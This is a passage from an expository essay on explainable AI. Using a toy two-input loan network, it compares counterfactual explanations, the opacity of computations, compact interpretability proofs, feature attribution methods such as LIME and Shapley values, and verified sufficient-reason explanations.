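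A trace can fail Woodward's test even when it is tiny. Suppose an applicant has missed payments but has held her job for a long time, so that a = 1 and b = 0. In the loan network, h1 = 1, h2 = 0 and s = 1. The version with −2 in the last step produces the same numbers, because −2 × 0 is also 0. If she had only just started her job, the loan network would still refuse her, but the other version would approve her. Since the two original traces are identical, neither is enough to determine whether the decision would change.

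Anyone who also has the weights can find the answer by running the network again with b = 1. A computer does this almost instantly, even for a large network, and nobody has to read either trace.

So there are good reasons to think that an explanation has to identify what made the difference, but they don't show that a person has to be able to understand it. Woodward's facts about what would have happened are true whether or not anyone knows them. The case for requiring that a person understand the explanation depends on why the applicant is asking. She may want to correct a mistake in her record or improve her chances next time, and she can't do either with a file she can't understand. A follower of Hempel could insist that the lender has explained the refusal, just not to her. That would change how the argument's conclusion is worded, but she still couldn't use the file.

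### A proof that nobody could read

Mathematicians had a similar argument about the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions share a colour. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 using more than a thousand hours of computer time. They listed nearly 1,500 arrangements of regions and showed that any smallest map needing five colours must contain at least one of them. The computer then checked that any map that needed five colours and contained one of these arrangements could be replaced by a smaller map that also needed five. There is therefore no smallest map that needs five colours, which means that no map needs five.

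Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem was a new kind of mathematics. Until then, proofs had been surveyable, meaning that a mathematician could check every step, but nobody could do that with this one. Mathematicians believed the theorem partly because they believed that the computer had worked properly, which is closer to how a physicist believes an experimental result.

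Mathematicians have become more confident in the four colour theorem since it was first proved. Neil Robertson and colleagues cut the list of arrangements to check to 633 in 1997, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier used a proof-checking program to verify the whole argument. The proof is still too long for a person to survey, and many mathematicians still feel that it doesn't explain why four colours are enough. Similarly, a customer with an execution proof can be sure of her score without having followed the computation.

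The mathematicians have one big advantage over a bank with a large network. They understand the plan of the proof, which takes a paragraph to describe, and leave only the individual cases to the computer. The bank usually has no such short description of how its network reaches a decision.

### Whether length is the only obstacle

A long computation can have a short explanation. A program that sorts a million names makes about 20 million comparisons, and nobody would read the trace. But anyone who knows that the program sorts alphabetically knows why Jones comes before Smith. Lee himself mentions a roundworm with 302 neurons, in which biologists have identified groups of neurons with specific functions. By 2023 he was suggesting, in *Deep Neural Networks, Explanations, and Rationality*, that the methods of psychology may be the best available for understanding language models. Psychologists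 don't explain behaviour one neuron at a time, so his suggestion leaves room for explaining a network at some level above the arithmetic.

Philosophers were discussing this problem before deep networks became common. In 2004, Paul Humphreys wrote about computer simulations in which "most steps in the process are not open to direct inspection and verification" (quoted in Doboszewski and Elder, 2026, *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*), and he called this epistemic opacity. In 2011 he gave a stricter definition, which Ratti (2026) discusses in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*. A process is essentially opaque to someone at a given time if her nature makes it impossible for her to know everything about the process that bears on what she can conclude from it. On this definition, a process that is opaque to a human can be transparent to something that reads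 faster.

Doboszewski and Elder prefer a broader idea of opacity, taken from Eric Winsberg's work on climate models: modellers may not fully understand why a model succeeds or fails, however few or many steps it takes. They apply this idea to simulations of the hot plasma around the black hole at the centre of our galaxy. Scientists wrote those simulations from known physics, so writing the rules evidently doesn't guarantee understanding the results.

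Kathleen Creel distinguished three kinds of transparency in 2020. Functional transparency is knowledge of how the algorithm works as a whole, structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out the algorithm, and run transparency is knowledge of what happened on a particular occasion, including the hardware and the input data. A trace gives the applicant a large part of run transparency, and she would also have structural transparency if the lender published its code. She could have both and still lack functional transparency, which she would need to understand how the network treats people like her.

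Someone can also understand how a network works without knowing what happened in a particular run. A person who understands the loan network perfectly may not notice that the lender's computer read the wrong customer's file. Only a record of the run would reveal that mistake, so such records are useful for finding errors even if they don't explain the decision.

### Søgaard's test

In 2023, the philosopher Anders Søgaard tried to find out which properties of deep networks make them opaque. He first distinguished two kinds of opacity. A network is inference-opaque if experts who inspect it can't say why, in general, it gives a certain output for a certain input, and training-opaque if they can't say how its weights came from its training data.

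His test is to take a model that everyone finds easy to understand, add one property of deep networks, and see if it becomes opaque. One of his simple models is a small decision tree, which is a set of nested if-then rules. The other is a Naive Bayes classifier, which combines separate pieces of evidence according to how often each one occurred with each answer in the past. He tried five properties:

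| Property | Meaning | Enough for inference-opacity? | Enough for training-opacity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | very many parameters | yes | no |
| Continuity | works with quantities that vary smoothly | no | no |
| Nonlinearity | outputs don't change in proportion to inputs | no | no |
| Instrumentality | hidden parts have no meaning fixed in advance | no | no |
| Incrementality | learns from small batches of examples in some order | no | yes, unless the order can't affect the result |

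Søgaard argues, mostly from everyday examples, that continuous quantities, ReLU and hidden neurons need not make a network hard to understand. A rule about people over a certain height and age uses continuous quantities but is easy to follow. ReLU works like a tax charged only above a threshold. Physicists use mass as shorthand for volume times density, and Søgaard sees no reason why a hidden neuron that combines two inputs should be harder to understand.

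Size alone can make a simple model's decision hard to follow. A model that only adds up evidence might classify a short film review as positive because four favourable words outweigh two unfavourable ones, but if the review is long enough, nobody can keep all the words in mind. Søgaard concludes that nothing inside a network is hidden during a forward pass. Someone could print out every number, and only complexity would make the printout hard to interpret. This is close to Lee's view, but Søgaard draws a more hopeful conclusion from it. If size is the problem, researchers can look for smaller models that behave almost like the large one, and measure how much accuracy they lose as those models shrink.

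One could object that Søgaard tests the properties separately, while real networks have several at once. He replies that some other learning methods are also large, incremental and full of parts without a fixed meaning, and that small versions of them are easy to understand. He knows of no small model that is inference-opaque. The trained neuron from Poole and Mackworth's textbook supports this. Its formula looks messy, but with inputs of 0 and 1 the neuron is essentially off when x is false and z is true, and on otherwise.

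John Zerilli put more weight on linearity, arguing in 2022 that a very large linear model remains intelligible because a person can inspect it piece by piece even if she can't take it all in at once. In a credit-scoring system with separate points for each item, a late payment has the same effect on the score whatever else is in the file. In the loan network, by contrast, raising b by 0.2 adds 0.2 to the score of someone with a = 0.3 and b = 0.3, but adds nothing if a is already 1. Søgaard replies that some nonlinear rules are trivially easy to understand, such as "report a confident answer if the probability is above 0.8 or below 0.2". Søgaard is right about that rule, but Zerilli's point still matters to a lender choosing which reasons to give in a letter, because the items in a file are much easier to rank when each has a fixed effect.

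Søgaard's definition also concerns how a model works "in general", but the applicant is asking about one decision. A balanced decision tree with a million possible endings is too big to memorise, yet each decision takes only 20 yes-or-no questions, which the lender could print on her letter. So a model can be inference-opaque because of its size while its individual decisions still have short explanations. Deep networks don't have this advantage, since one forward pass typically uses most of the weights.

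A hash function seems to pose the opposite problem. It has no trained weights and can be described completely in a few pages. But nobody can say why one file gives a string that begins with 7 and another doesn't without going through thousands of steps of arithmetic. Søgaard could count those steps as a kind of size, but the sorting program has far more steps and is easy to explain. Whether a computation can be explained seems to depend on whether it has a short and accurate description, and the number of parameters is only a rough guide to that.

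Ratti reports that Humphreys, in his later work, attributed the opacity of deep networks to what they represent as well as to the length of their computations, because the content is spread over many parts and the machine has built it without human concepts. Humphreys worried that this would push scientists out of their own work. Ratti thinks this is too pessimistic, because people still control other important components of these systems.

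Doboszewski and Elder argue that scientists can often rely on a method even when it is opaque. If astronomers use machine learning to turn radio signals into a picture of a black hole, they can check the picture independently with other methods, and then have little need to understand how the model produced it. A lender can check its network's overall record in a similar way, but an individual refusal is harder to check, because the applicant never gets the loan and the lender never finds out whether she would have repaid it.

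### Explaining an output by its training examples

A doctor can justify a diagnosis by pointing to a patch on an X-ray, or by saying that the patient's symptoms match those of earlier patients who had cancer. Some researchers try to explain a network's output in the second way, by finding the training examples that influenced it most. A bank might then tell an applicant that it refused her a loan because earlier customers with similar records had defaulted.

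Søgaard considers these explanations generally unreliable and hard to evaluate. Two networks that start with different random weights will respond to different examples, even if they see the same data in the same order. Two identical copies of a network will also diverge if they see the data in different orders.

A model with a single weight shows why the order of the examples matters. Suppose the weight starts at 0 and each example moves it halfway towards that example's answer. The answer is 1 for example A and 0 for example B.

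- If A comes first, the weight goes from 0 to 0.5 and then to 0.25. Without B, it would have ended at 0.5.
- If B comes first, the weight stays at 0 and then goes to 0.5. Without B, it would still have ended at 0.5.

So B halves the final weight in one run and has no effect in the other. If these were past customers and a lender blamed a refusal on customer B, that explanation would depend on the order in which the computer happened to read the files.

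Someone with a full record of the training could at least repeat it without B and see what changed. Søgaard considers a network's training inaccessible only if that record is missing. Stein and Raidl (2026) are less optimistic in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*. They point out that network designers have full access to the training process and still find its results surprising. During training, each change to the weights affects the next, and small initial differences can grow large. Stein and Raidl argue that these features are fundamental to how networks learn, so some of the opacity may be impossible to remove.

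They want to understand how learning unfolds, which is a broader question than Søgaard's about how particular weights came from particular data. But a complete record of training has the same weakness as a trace, and it is far longer. Lee estimates that training takes many orders of magnitude more operations than a single decision.

### Measuring understanding by the length of a proof

If a good explanation is a short description of a long computation, it should be possible to test whether someone has one. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to do this with formal proofs. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out, from a network's weights, an algorithm that people can understand. If researchers have understood the algorithm, they should be able to use that understanding to prove something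 about the network in fewer steps than they could without it.

Suppose someone wants to prove that the loan network's score is always a + b, capped at 1, for inputs given to two decimal places.

- Someone who knows nothing about the network can run all 101 × 101 = 10,201 combinations.
- Someone who notices that both hidden neurons use only the total t = a + b needs to check just 201 values of t.
- Someone who also understands what the ReLUs do needs two cases. If t is at most 1, then h2 = 0 and s = t. If t is more than 1, then s = t − (t − 1) = 1.

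All three proofs establish the same fact with certainty. The first requires no understanding of the mechanism, and each later one is shorter because its author understands more of it.

Gross and colleagues set out to prove lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers trained to pick the largest of K numbers. Such a bound guarantees that a network is right on at least a certain share of all possible inputs. The researchers wrote 102 computer-assisted proof strategies and tested them on networks trained from 151 random starting points, with four values of K. Running every input soon becomes impractical as K grows. With 64 possible numbers, there are about 17 million lists of four and more than 10¹⁸ lists of ten.

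Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism and to provide more of it. More faithful accounts of the network also gave tighter bounds, closer to its true accuracy. Gross and colleagues call the main difficulty "compounding structureless errors". Trained weights follow a neat pattern only approximately, and the deviations have no structure that a proof can use. A short proof therefore has to assume the worst case for each deviation, and these worst-case errors add up.

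*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) used the same method to choose between rival explanations of networks that learn to combine operations such as rearrangements of four or five objects. Trying every input gives a perfect bound without explaining the mechanism. For five objects, this means trying 14,400 pairs, since there are 120 rearrangements. The paper turns its own interpretation and earlier ones into proofs, and finds that its own gives tighter bounds with less computation. It concludes that the earlier accounts did not fully explain the networks.

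*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) studies networks that add numbers the way a 12-hour clock does, so that 9 + 5 = 2. Researchers had already described much of the algorithm but had treated the layer of ReLU neurons as a black box. The paper shows that this layer approximates an integral, with each neuron supplying one small piece of the area under a curve, and supports this with a formal proof.

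A short proof doesn't always mean that a person has understood something. The interval bounds for the loan network covered infinitely many applicants in three sums, and a verifier can find such bounds automatically. Still, it is fair to ask anyone who claims to know how a network works for a proof that is shorter than running the network on every input.

So far, people have had to write these proofs by hand, which *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies as the main obstacle to using them on larger models. The paper tries to derive a proof from a sparse crosscoder, a separate program that learns to describe a network's internal values using a small number of active features. It does not resolve how to turn an understanding of one part of the attention mechanism into a formal proof.

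## Explaining a decision by its inputs

An applicant can ask what in her record led to the refusal without asking how the network works in general. Computer scientists can answer her with several methods that relate the output to the inputs and mostly ignore the computation in between. The loan network is a good test of these methods because we can inspect every part of it. The applicant again has a = 1 and b = 1, the worst possible values for missed payments and short employment.

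### Dividing the score among the inputs

An attribution is a set of numbers that divides one output among the input features. The simplest is the gradient, which is the slope of the score with respect to each input. Training also uses gradients, but those measure the effect of changing the weights, while these measure the effect of changing the applicant's record. Both of her hidden neurons are on, since their sums are 2 and 1. A small change in a therefore changes h1 and h2 by the same amount, and the score is h1 − h2, so:

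slope for a = 1 − 1 = 0

The slope for b is 0 for the same reason. This is accurate, because a slightly better payment record would not change her score. But the two zero slopes explain little, since they attribute no part of the refusal to either feature. Someone else with a = 0.3 and b = 0.3 has a lower score, but her slope is 1 for both features because her second hidden neuron is off.

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016), uses larger changes. It runs the network on many altered copies of the input and fits a linear formula to the results, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. The formula's coefficients are the attribution.

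In a simple version for the loan network, each copy either keeps a feature at 1 or sets it to 0, and each feature set to 0 multiplies the copy's weight by some number w. The coefficient for a is then the average score of the copies that keep a, minus the average score of those that don't. The first average is 1. The second is the share of copies that keep b, which is 1/(1 + w). So the coefficient is

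1 − 1/(1 + w) = w/(1 + w)

and b gets the same. If all copies count equally, w is 1 and each feature gets 1/2. If every change halves a copy's weight, each gets 1/3. As w shrinks towards 0, so do the coefficients, until they match the gradient. Nothing in the network determines w.

Shapley values come from a 1953 paper by the mathematician Lloyd Shapley on how to divide a team's winnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee popularised them for machine learning, under the name SHAP, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). The method starts from a baseline, such as an applicant with no problems, and switches the features to the real applicant's values one at a time. Each feature gets credit for the change in score when it switches. From the baseline (0, 0) there are two possible orders:

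- If a switches first, the score goes from 0 to 1, and then b adds nothing. So a gets 1 and b gets 0.
- If b switches first, b gets 1 and a gets 0.

The Shapley value is the average over all orders, so each feature gets 1/2. With n features, an exact calculation can require the network's score for 2ⁿ combinations. For the 291 ordinary features in Nubank's records, that is about 4 × 10⁸⁷ combinations, so software usually estimates the values from a sample.

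The choice of baseline matters much as the comparison does in van Fraassen's account of "why" questions. For the applicant with a = 0.3 and b = 0.3, short employment accounts for the whole difference in score if the baseline is the neighbour who has held a job longer, and missed payments account for it if the baseline is the neighbour with the better payment record.

### Sufficient reasons and counterfactuals

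A sufficient reason is a set of features that, held fixed, guarantees the output whatever values the other features take. For the applicant with missed payments (a = 1) and short employment (b = 1), missed payments alone are a sufficient reason, because the score is a + b, capped at 1, and so is 1 for every b. Short employment alone is also sufficient. The two features together are sufficient but not minimal, because either one can be dropped. The empty set isn't sufficient, because the lender approves someone with a = 0 and b = 0. The applicant therefore has exactly two minimal sufficient reasons, a alone and b alone.

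A counterfactual explanation gives a change to the input that would have changed the output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell made the case for telling people about such changes in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017). The obvious one to look for is the smallest. If the size of a change is the total movement in both features, the applicant has to move by

(1 − a) + (1 − b) = 2 − (a + b)

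where a and b are her new values. The lender approves only if a + b is below 0.5, so she has to move by just over 1.5. She can split this in many ways. The points (0.49, 0), (0, 0.49) and (0.24, 0.25) are all equally close to her, and so is every other point with a + b = 0.49.

The answer depends on the measure of distance. With straight-line distance, the nearest point is in the middle of the range, near (0.25, 0.25). If a change in employment counts as twice as hard as a change in payment record, the nearest point has a = 0 and b just under 0.5. Wachter and colleagues suggest scaling each feature by how much it varies between people, which is reasonable but has little to do with what a particular person can change.

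| Kind of answer | Missed payments (a) | Short employment (b) | What somebody had to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | to consider only tiny changes |
| LIME, halving the weight for each change | 1/3 | 1/3 | the weights |
| Shapley values | 1/2 | 1/2 | the baseline |
| Minimal sufficient reason | enough alone | enough alone | the values the other feature may take |
| Nearest counterfactual | must fall below 0.5 | must fall below 0.5 | the measure of distance |

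The table contains no mistakes. Even if the lender published the weights, proved that it ran the network correctly and proved every property a regulator asked for, the table would still have all five rows.

In the last two rows, either problem is enough for a refusal, so fixing only one is not enough for a loan. The lender refuses as long as any sufficient reason remains, so a successful change has to alter at least one feature in every sufficient reason, which here means both features. *VERIX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) describes a similar relationship between the features that preserve a network's output and those that can change it.

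### Methods that fail their own tests

The loan network shows that correct methods can disagree, and some methods have also proved unreliable on real networks. A saliency map is an attribution for a picture, drawn by colouring each pixel according to its gradient or some variation on it. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues took a trained photo classifier and replaced its weights with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting from the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains the network's decisions ought to change. Plain gradient maps did change, but guided backpropagation, a popular method that produces much sharper maps, gave nearly the same map as before. Some of the maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without using any network.

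Binder and colleagues pointed out two weaknesses of this test in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2023). A neuron with a large value will probably still have a large effect on the output after the layers above it are randomized, so maps should change only partly. Binder and colleagues also showed that meaningless maps can score well. Passing the test is therefore weak evidence for a method, but a map that barely changes is still hard to defend as an explanation of what the network learned.

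Krishna, Han and colleagues compared six attribution methods in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), using four data sets, including one of German loan records. The methods often differed on which features mattered most, in what order, and even whether a feature pushed the output up or down. The data scientists they studied mostly settled such disagreements by habit, for example by trusting the method they knew best. The disagreements are worrying, but they don't show which methods were wrong, or whether any were.

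More recent work has compared some methods with a standard that doesn't depend on another attribution. Anchors, a successor to LIME, looks for a set of features that nearly guarantees the output, and so does a method called SIS. A verifier can check whether such a set really is sufficient. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, did this for 100 pictures from each of three data sets, allowing only small changes to the remaining pixels:

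| Pictures | Anchors: sets that were sufficient | SIS: sets that were sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 25% | 22% |
| Small photographs | 3% | 0% |
| Traffic signs | 17% | 6% |

This is a strict standard, since Anchors is only meant to find a set that works with high probability, while a verifier searches for a single failure. Wu and colleagues ran a less strict test in which they kept the pixels that Anchors had chosen and replaced the rest with parts of other pictures. Only 37 of 100 explanations for digits and 15 of 100 for traffic signs held through all 1,000 replacements. Fifteen of the digit explanations and 28 of the traffic-sign ones failed within the first ten. Later failures are weaker evidence against Anchors, because a set that works 99.9% of the time still has about a 63% chance of failing at least once in 1,000 tries.

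### An impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024) that some attributions are unreliable for certain purposes, even when a program computes them correctly. The theorems cover methods that are complete and linear. In a complete method, the attributions add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the baseline's. In a linear method, the attribution for the sum of two networks is the sum of their attributions. Shapley values and integrated gradients have both properties. Integrated gradients averages each feature's slope along a straight line from the baseline to the applicant, then multiplies that average by the distance the feature has moved. For the loan network it also gives 1/2 and 1/2, because both slopes are 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second.

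The theorems also assume that the network could be any member of a fairly rich family that includes functions that bend often enough. ReLU networks easily meet this condition. Someone who sees only the attribution might want to infer how the score behaves near the applicant, for instance whether a better payment record would lower it. No matter what rule she uses, she can't guarantee that she will do better than random guessing across the whole family.

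The reason is easy to see with a second lender, whose network has three hidden neurons. With t = a + b, its score is

ReLU(t) − 3 × ReLU(t − 1) + 4 × ReLU(t − 1.5)

This gives 0, 1 and 1 when t is 0, 1 and 2, the same as the loan network. The Shapley values for the applicant depend only on those corner cases, so they are again 1/2 and 1/2. Now suppose she improves her payment record from a = 1 to a = 0.7. At the first lender her score is still 1 and she gets nothing. At the second it is

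1.7 − 3 × 0.7 + 4 × 0.2 = 0.4

and she gets the loan. Her attribution was identical at both lenders, so she could not have learned from it where a better payment record would help.

A theorem about a whole family shows that an attribution needs to be combined with other knowledge of the network. It doesn't show that Shapley values mislead people about typical credit networks, which may bend much less than this one. A property check can sometimes supply the missing knowledge. The second lender's score falls from 1 to 0 as t goes from 1 to 1.5, so its network would fail a check that more missed payments never lower the score. If a network passes that check and has the same corner scores, the applicant can work out that a better payment record won't help her by itself, because her score would be 1 even with no missed payments, and missed payments can't lower it.

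Plain gradients are not complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. They distinguish the two lenders, since the second network's slope at (1, 1) is 1 − 3 + 4 = 2, but they only describe the effect of tiny changes to the input. Bilodeau and colleagues advise people to decide what they want to know and then test it by running the network on changed inputs. For the applicant who wonders about a = 0.7, this takes one forward pass.

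### Proving that a reason is sufficient

One forward pass can't establish a sufficient reason, but a verifier can prove one. Wu and colleagues built VeriX around a simple procedure, which starts with every feature fixed and tries to free them one at a time. For the loan applicant it would run as follows:

- Free a and keep b = 1. The verifier proves that the lender refuses for every value of a, so a stays free.
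- Free b as well. The verifier finds that the lender approves someone with a = 0 and b = 0, so b has to stay fixed.
- No features are left. The explanation is b alone.

Each time the verifier fails to free a feature, its counterexample is also a counterfactual explanation, so VeriX produces these at no extra cost.

If the procedure had started with b, the explanation would have been a alone. Both explanations are minimal, and only the order determines which one the procedure returns. A lender that picks the order can therefore pick which reason to report. Wu and colleagues measure how much the network's confidence changes when each pixel changes, then free the pixels in order, starting with those that affect it least. Their explanations for handwritten digits averaged 181 pixels, compared with 294 for a random order. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for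 Neural Networks*, found a bigger effect on a small network for traffic signs, where one order left 737 pixels fixed and another left 352.

Even if no feature can be removed from an explanation, a shorter one may exist. Refaeli and colleagues note that finding the shortest is much harder for general networks, because it can take exponentially many verification queries, each of which is NP-hard. Additive networks are an exception because they compute a separate number from each feature and add the numbers up. The effect of letting one feature vary then doesn't depend on the others, so the number of queries grows only linearly with the number of features.

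Older credit scores with separate points for each item have this additive form, but the loan network doesn't, because h2 responds to the two features together. Refaeli and colleagues prove that the problem becomes hard again once a network can combine even a small fixed number of features at a time. They recover some of the speed in two ways, by limiting how much the combinations overlap and by requiring a stricter kind of sufficiency, under which each part of the network may use its own value for the same free feature. An explanation that meets this stricter standard is still sufficient in the ordinary sense, but it may include unnecessary features.

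### Making the proofs faster

Freeing features one at a time takes one query per feature, or 784 for a picture of 28 by 28 pixels. A verifier can't check every feature separately and then free all those that pass, because two features may each be irrelevant alone but critical together, as Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) point out in *FAME*. For the loan applicant, either a or b can be freed while the other stays fixed, but freeing both would leave an empty explanation for a decision that can change.

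FAME gets around this by adding up the worst-case effects of the freed features and keeping the total within the score's margin above the cut-off. It can add them because its verifier uses sloping lines as bounds, which give each feature a separate worst-case effect. In the loan network, t lies between 0 and 2, and over that range ReLU(t − 1) never exceeds t/2. The score is therefore at least t − t/2 = t/2. For the applicant this bound is 1, which is 0.5 above the cut-off. Freeing either a or b can lower the bound by 0.5, so FAME can free one of them but not both.

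On one traffic-sign network, this method took 7.4 seconds and left 322 pixels fixed, while an improved version of VeriX took 185 seconds and left 338 fixed. On another traffic-sign network, this method gave a longer explanation than the improved VeriX, with 333 fixed pixels compared to 313.

Bassan and colleagues shrink the network instead. They merge neurons that behave alike and widen the output into a range guaranteed to contain the original network's output. Any set of features sufficient for the small network is therefore sufficient for the original. If the small network is too crude for a conclusive result, the method splits some of the merged neurons and tries again. The method cut the average time for traffic signs from about six and a half hours to under three, and for digits from 208 to 122 seconds.

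De Palma and colleagues try to make better use of verifier queries that time out. Earlier methods added a feature to the explanation whenever the verifier couldn't decide about it. On large networks this happens so often that the explanation fills up with features that may not matter. De Palma and colleagues put undecided features in a separate group and let them vary in later queries, which makes counterexamples easier to find. The features end up sorted into those proven free to vary, those with a counterexample, and those still undecided.

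| Work | Network | Picture | Allowed change per pixel | Pixels fixed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | two hidden layers of 10 neurons | digit, 784 pixels | 5% | 181 | 3 minutes |
| Wu and colleagues | small convolutional network | traffic sign, 1,024 pixels | 0.5% | 357 | 14 minutes |
| Bassan and colleagues | seven hidden layers of 200 neurons | digit | 1% | 153 | 95 seconds |
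| Boumazouza and colleagues, with a final check | convolutional network | traffic sign | 1% | 322 | 2 minutes |
| De Palma and colleagues | about 230,000 ReLUs | digit | 25% | 457, of which 249 undecided | 74 minutes |
| De Palma and colleagues | about 230,000 ReLUs | small photograph | 6% | 733, of which 266 undecided | 109 minutes |

A convolutional network applies the same small group of weights all over a picture. The rows aren't directly comparable, because the computers and the allowed changes differ, and De Palma and colleagues averaged their last two results over only three pictures each. Still, the limits are fairly clear. The largest network here has about 17 million parameters, roughly a twentieth as many as the larger credit network that Braithwaite and colleagues tested, and its makers had trained it to be easy to verify. Boumazouza and colleagues also report explanations for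 a ResNet, a deeper type of image classifier, and believe these are the first formal explanations of such a complex network.

### What the proof guarantees

A VeriX-style proof guarantees that the output stays the same if the fixed features keep their values and every other feature changes by no more than the allowed amount. This guarantee is weaker than that of a full sufficient reason, which lets the other features take any value. The proof also covers every combination of values within the allowed range, including some that no real picture or applicant would have. The procedure may therefore keep a feature fixed because of a counterexample that would never occur.

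The explanation depends heavily on how much the pixels are allowed to change. For one digit classifier, Bassan and colleagues found that the average explanation grew from 59 pixels to 219 as the limit rose from 0.7% to 1.2%. Wu and colleagues show a handwritten zero in which every pixel is irrelevant at 1%, because no change that small can alter the network's answer. They suggest drawing the explanations for many limits on one picture and letting the user choose a limit.

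The loan applicant would have the same problem. If each of her features may move by up to 0.75, then a and b are both at least 0.25, so the score is at least 0.5 and the lender refuses. The proven explanation for her refusal is therefore the empty set at any limit up to 0.75. At 0.8 it becomes either "missed payments" or "short employment", depending on the order in which the features are checked.

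Even a correct proof is easy to misread. Papers on the subject often call the free features "irrelevant". If the procedure returns b alone, missed payments are irrelevant only in that changing them would not have helped while b stayed at 1. They would still have been enough on their own to cause a rejection. Wu and colleagues suggest that formal explanations could reveal bias, for example by including skin tone in the explanation of a medical diagnosis. This works if skin tone appears in the explanation, but if it doesn't, another equally minimal explanation may still include it.

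### Whether hundreds of pixels explain anything

De Palma and colleagues say that a standard explanation for their largest digit classifier is too coarse to be meaningful. These explanations covered an average of 452 of the 784 pixels and took about four hours each to compute. The whole image is always a sufficient reason, so an explanation that includes more than half of it is only a small improvement.

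The number of pixels isn't a perfect guide, though, because people don't read pictures one pixel at a time. For traffic signs, Wu and colleagues found explanations that traced the arrow or number on the sign and left out the scenery. A person can take in such a shape at a glance, even if it contains 300 pixels. Their digit explanations were more scattered. Many of the fixed pixels were in the blank background, and the counterexamples showed that filling in certain blank areas could change the network's answer to another digit. A person who looked only at the bright pixels would have missed this. De Palma and colleagues make a similar case for their three groups. For one digit, the pixels with counterexamples formed a small part of the picture and suggested how the digit could turn into another one.

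A loan file has no such shape. If a proof fixed 150 of Nubank's 291 ordinary features, the applicant would have a list of 150 items that they couldn't take in at a glance. The proof could still be useful to a regulator, but the regulator might only want to know whether one particular feature could have changed the decision. Checking that takes one query and doesn't require an explanation.

### When different questions excuse different answers

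Defenders of these methods often explain their disagreement by saying that different methods answer different questions. This is right for the rows of the loan table. An applicant who wants to know what to change before she applies again needs a counterfactual. If she suspects that a false entry about missed payments cost her the loan, she needs to know whether the lender would have refused her without it. It would have, because her short employment was a sufficient reason. If she wants to divide the difference between her score and a particular other person's among the inputs, she can use Shapley values. Once the question and the settings are fixed, each of these has a definite answer, and the answers are consistent with each other.

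In *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026) extend this idea by asking the user to name the mistake she is worried about. They also distinguish "if only" questions, about what would have changed the output, from "even if" questions, about what would not have. A car that mistakes a stop sign for a "no passing" sign is less dangerous than one that mistakes it for a 60 km/h limit, but VeriX has to rule out both mistakes at once. Their system, ViTaX, ranks the pixels by how strongly they push the network towards the named mistake. It then uses a verifier to find the longest run of top-ranked pixels that can all change slightly without causing that mistake. The pixels in the explanation therefore change while the others stay fixed, which reverses the usual arrangement. Their search takes about ten queries for a picture of 784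 pixels, rather than one per pixel.

The defence is much weaker when two methods are meant to answer the same question. Two runs of LIME with different weights are both meant to describe the network "near" the applicant, and she has no reason to prefer either. The defence also doesn't help a method that fails at its own task, such as a saliency map that stays the same when the network's weights are randomized, or a method that labels a set of features sufficient when it isn't. And it fails when people use the answer to one question to answer another, as Bilodeau and colleagues warn. For example, a lender may compute Shapley values correctly, and the applicant may then treat them as advice.

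The defence also requires that somebody asked a specific question. The lender's letter has to give reasons, and "which of my two problems was the reason?" has no single correct answer for the applicant with a = 1 and b = 1. The lender could tell her that either problem was enough and that she would have to reduce both. That explanation is short and true, and it gives her more information than any single row of the table.

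With more features, a lender can't always list the reasons this way. Suppose it refuses anyone with at least ten problems out of a possible 20, and an applicant has all 20. Any ten of them form a minimal sufficient reason, so she has 184,756 of these. A verifier would return just one, which would depend on the order in which it freed the features. Someone who knew the rule could tell her in a sentence that she had 20 problems and that ten were enough for a refusal. But to know the rule, they would have to understand more about the network than its response to her case.

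## Why it is hard to say which part of a network is responsible

A lender that wanted to state the rule its network follows would have to look at the hidden neurons, and could start by finding out which of them produced the refusal. Lawyers use the but-for test to decide whether an act caused a harm: it did if the harm would not have happened but for the act. Under the same test, a component of a network is responsible for an output if ablating it, by switching it off or replacing its value, changes that output.

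In the loan network, the applicant with a = 1 and b = 1 has h1 = 2 and h2 = 1. Setting h1 to 0 gives a score of 0 − 1 = −1, and she gets the loan, so h1 passes the test. Setting h2 to 0 gives a score of 2, and the lender still refuses, so h2 fails. These results don't help with her letter, because both neurons depend on the sum a + b, and neither represents missed payments or short employment alone.

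### A second loan network

The test ought to work better on a network with a neuron for a single factor. Here is one, with the same inputs and the same cut-off of 0.5:

g1 = ReLU(a)

g2 = ReLU(b − a)

s = g1 + g2

The neuron g1 depends only on missed payments, while g2 measures the amount by which short employment exceeds missed payments. Together they make the score equal to the larger of a and b.

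| Missed payments (a) | Short employment (b) | g1 | g2 | s | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | approve |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | refuse |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | refuse |

The scores match the original loan network's in all four corner cases but differ in between. For example, someone with a = 0.3 and b = 0.3 now scores 0.3 and gets the loan.

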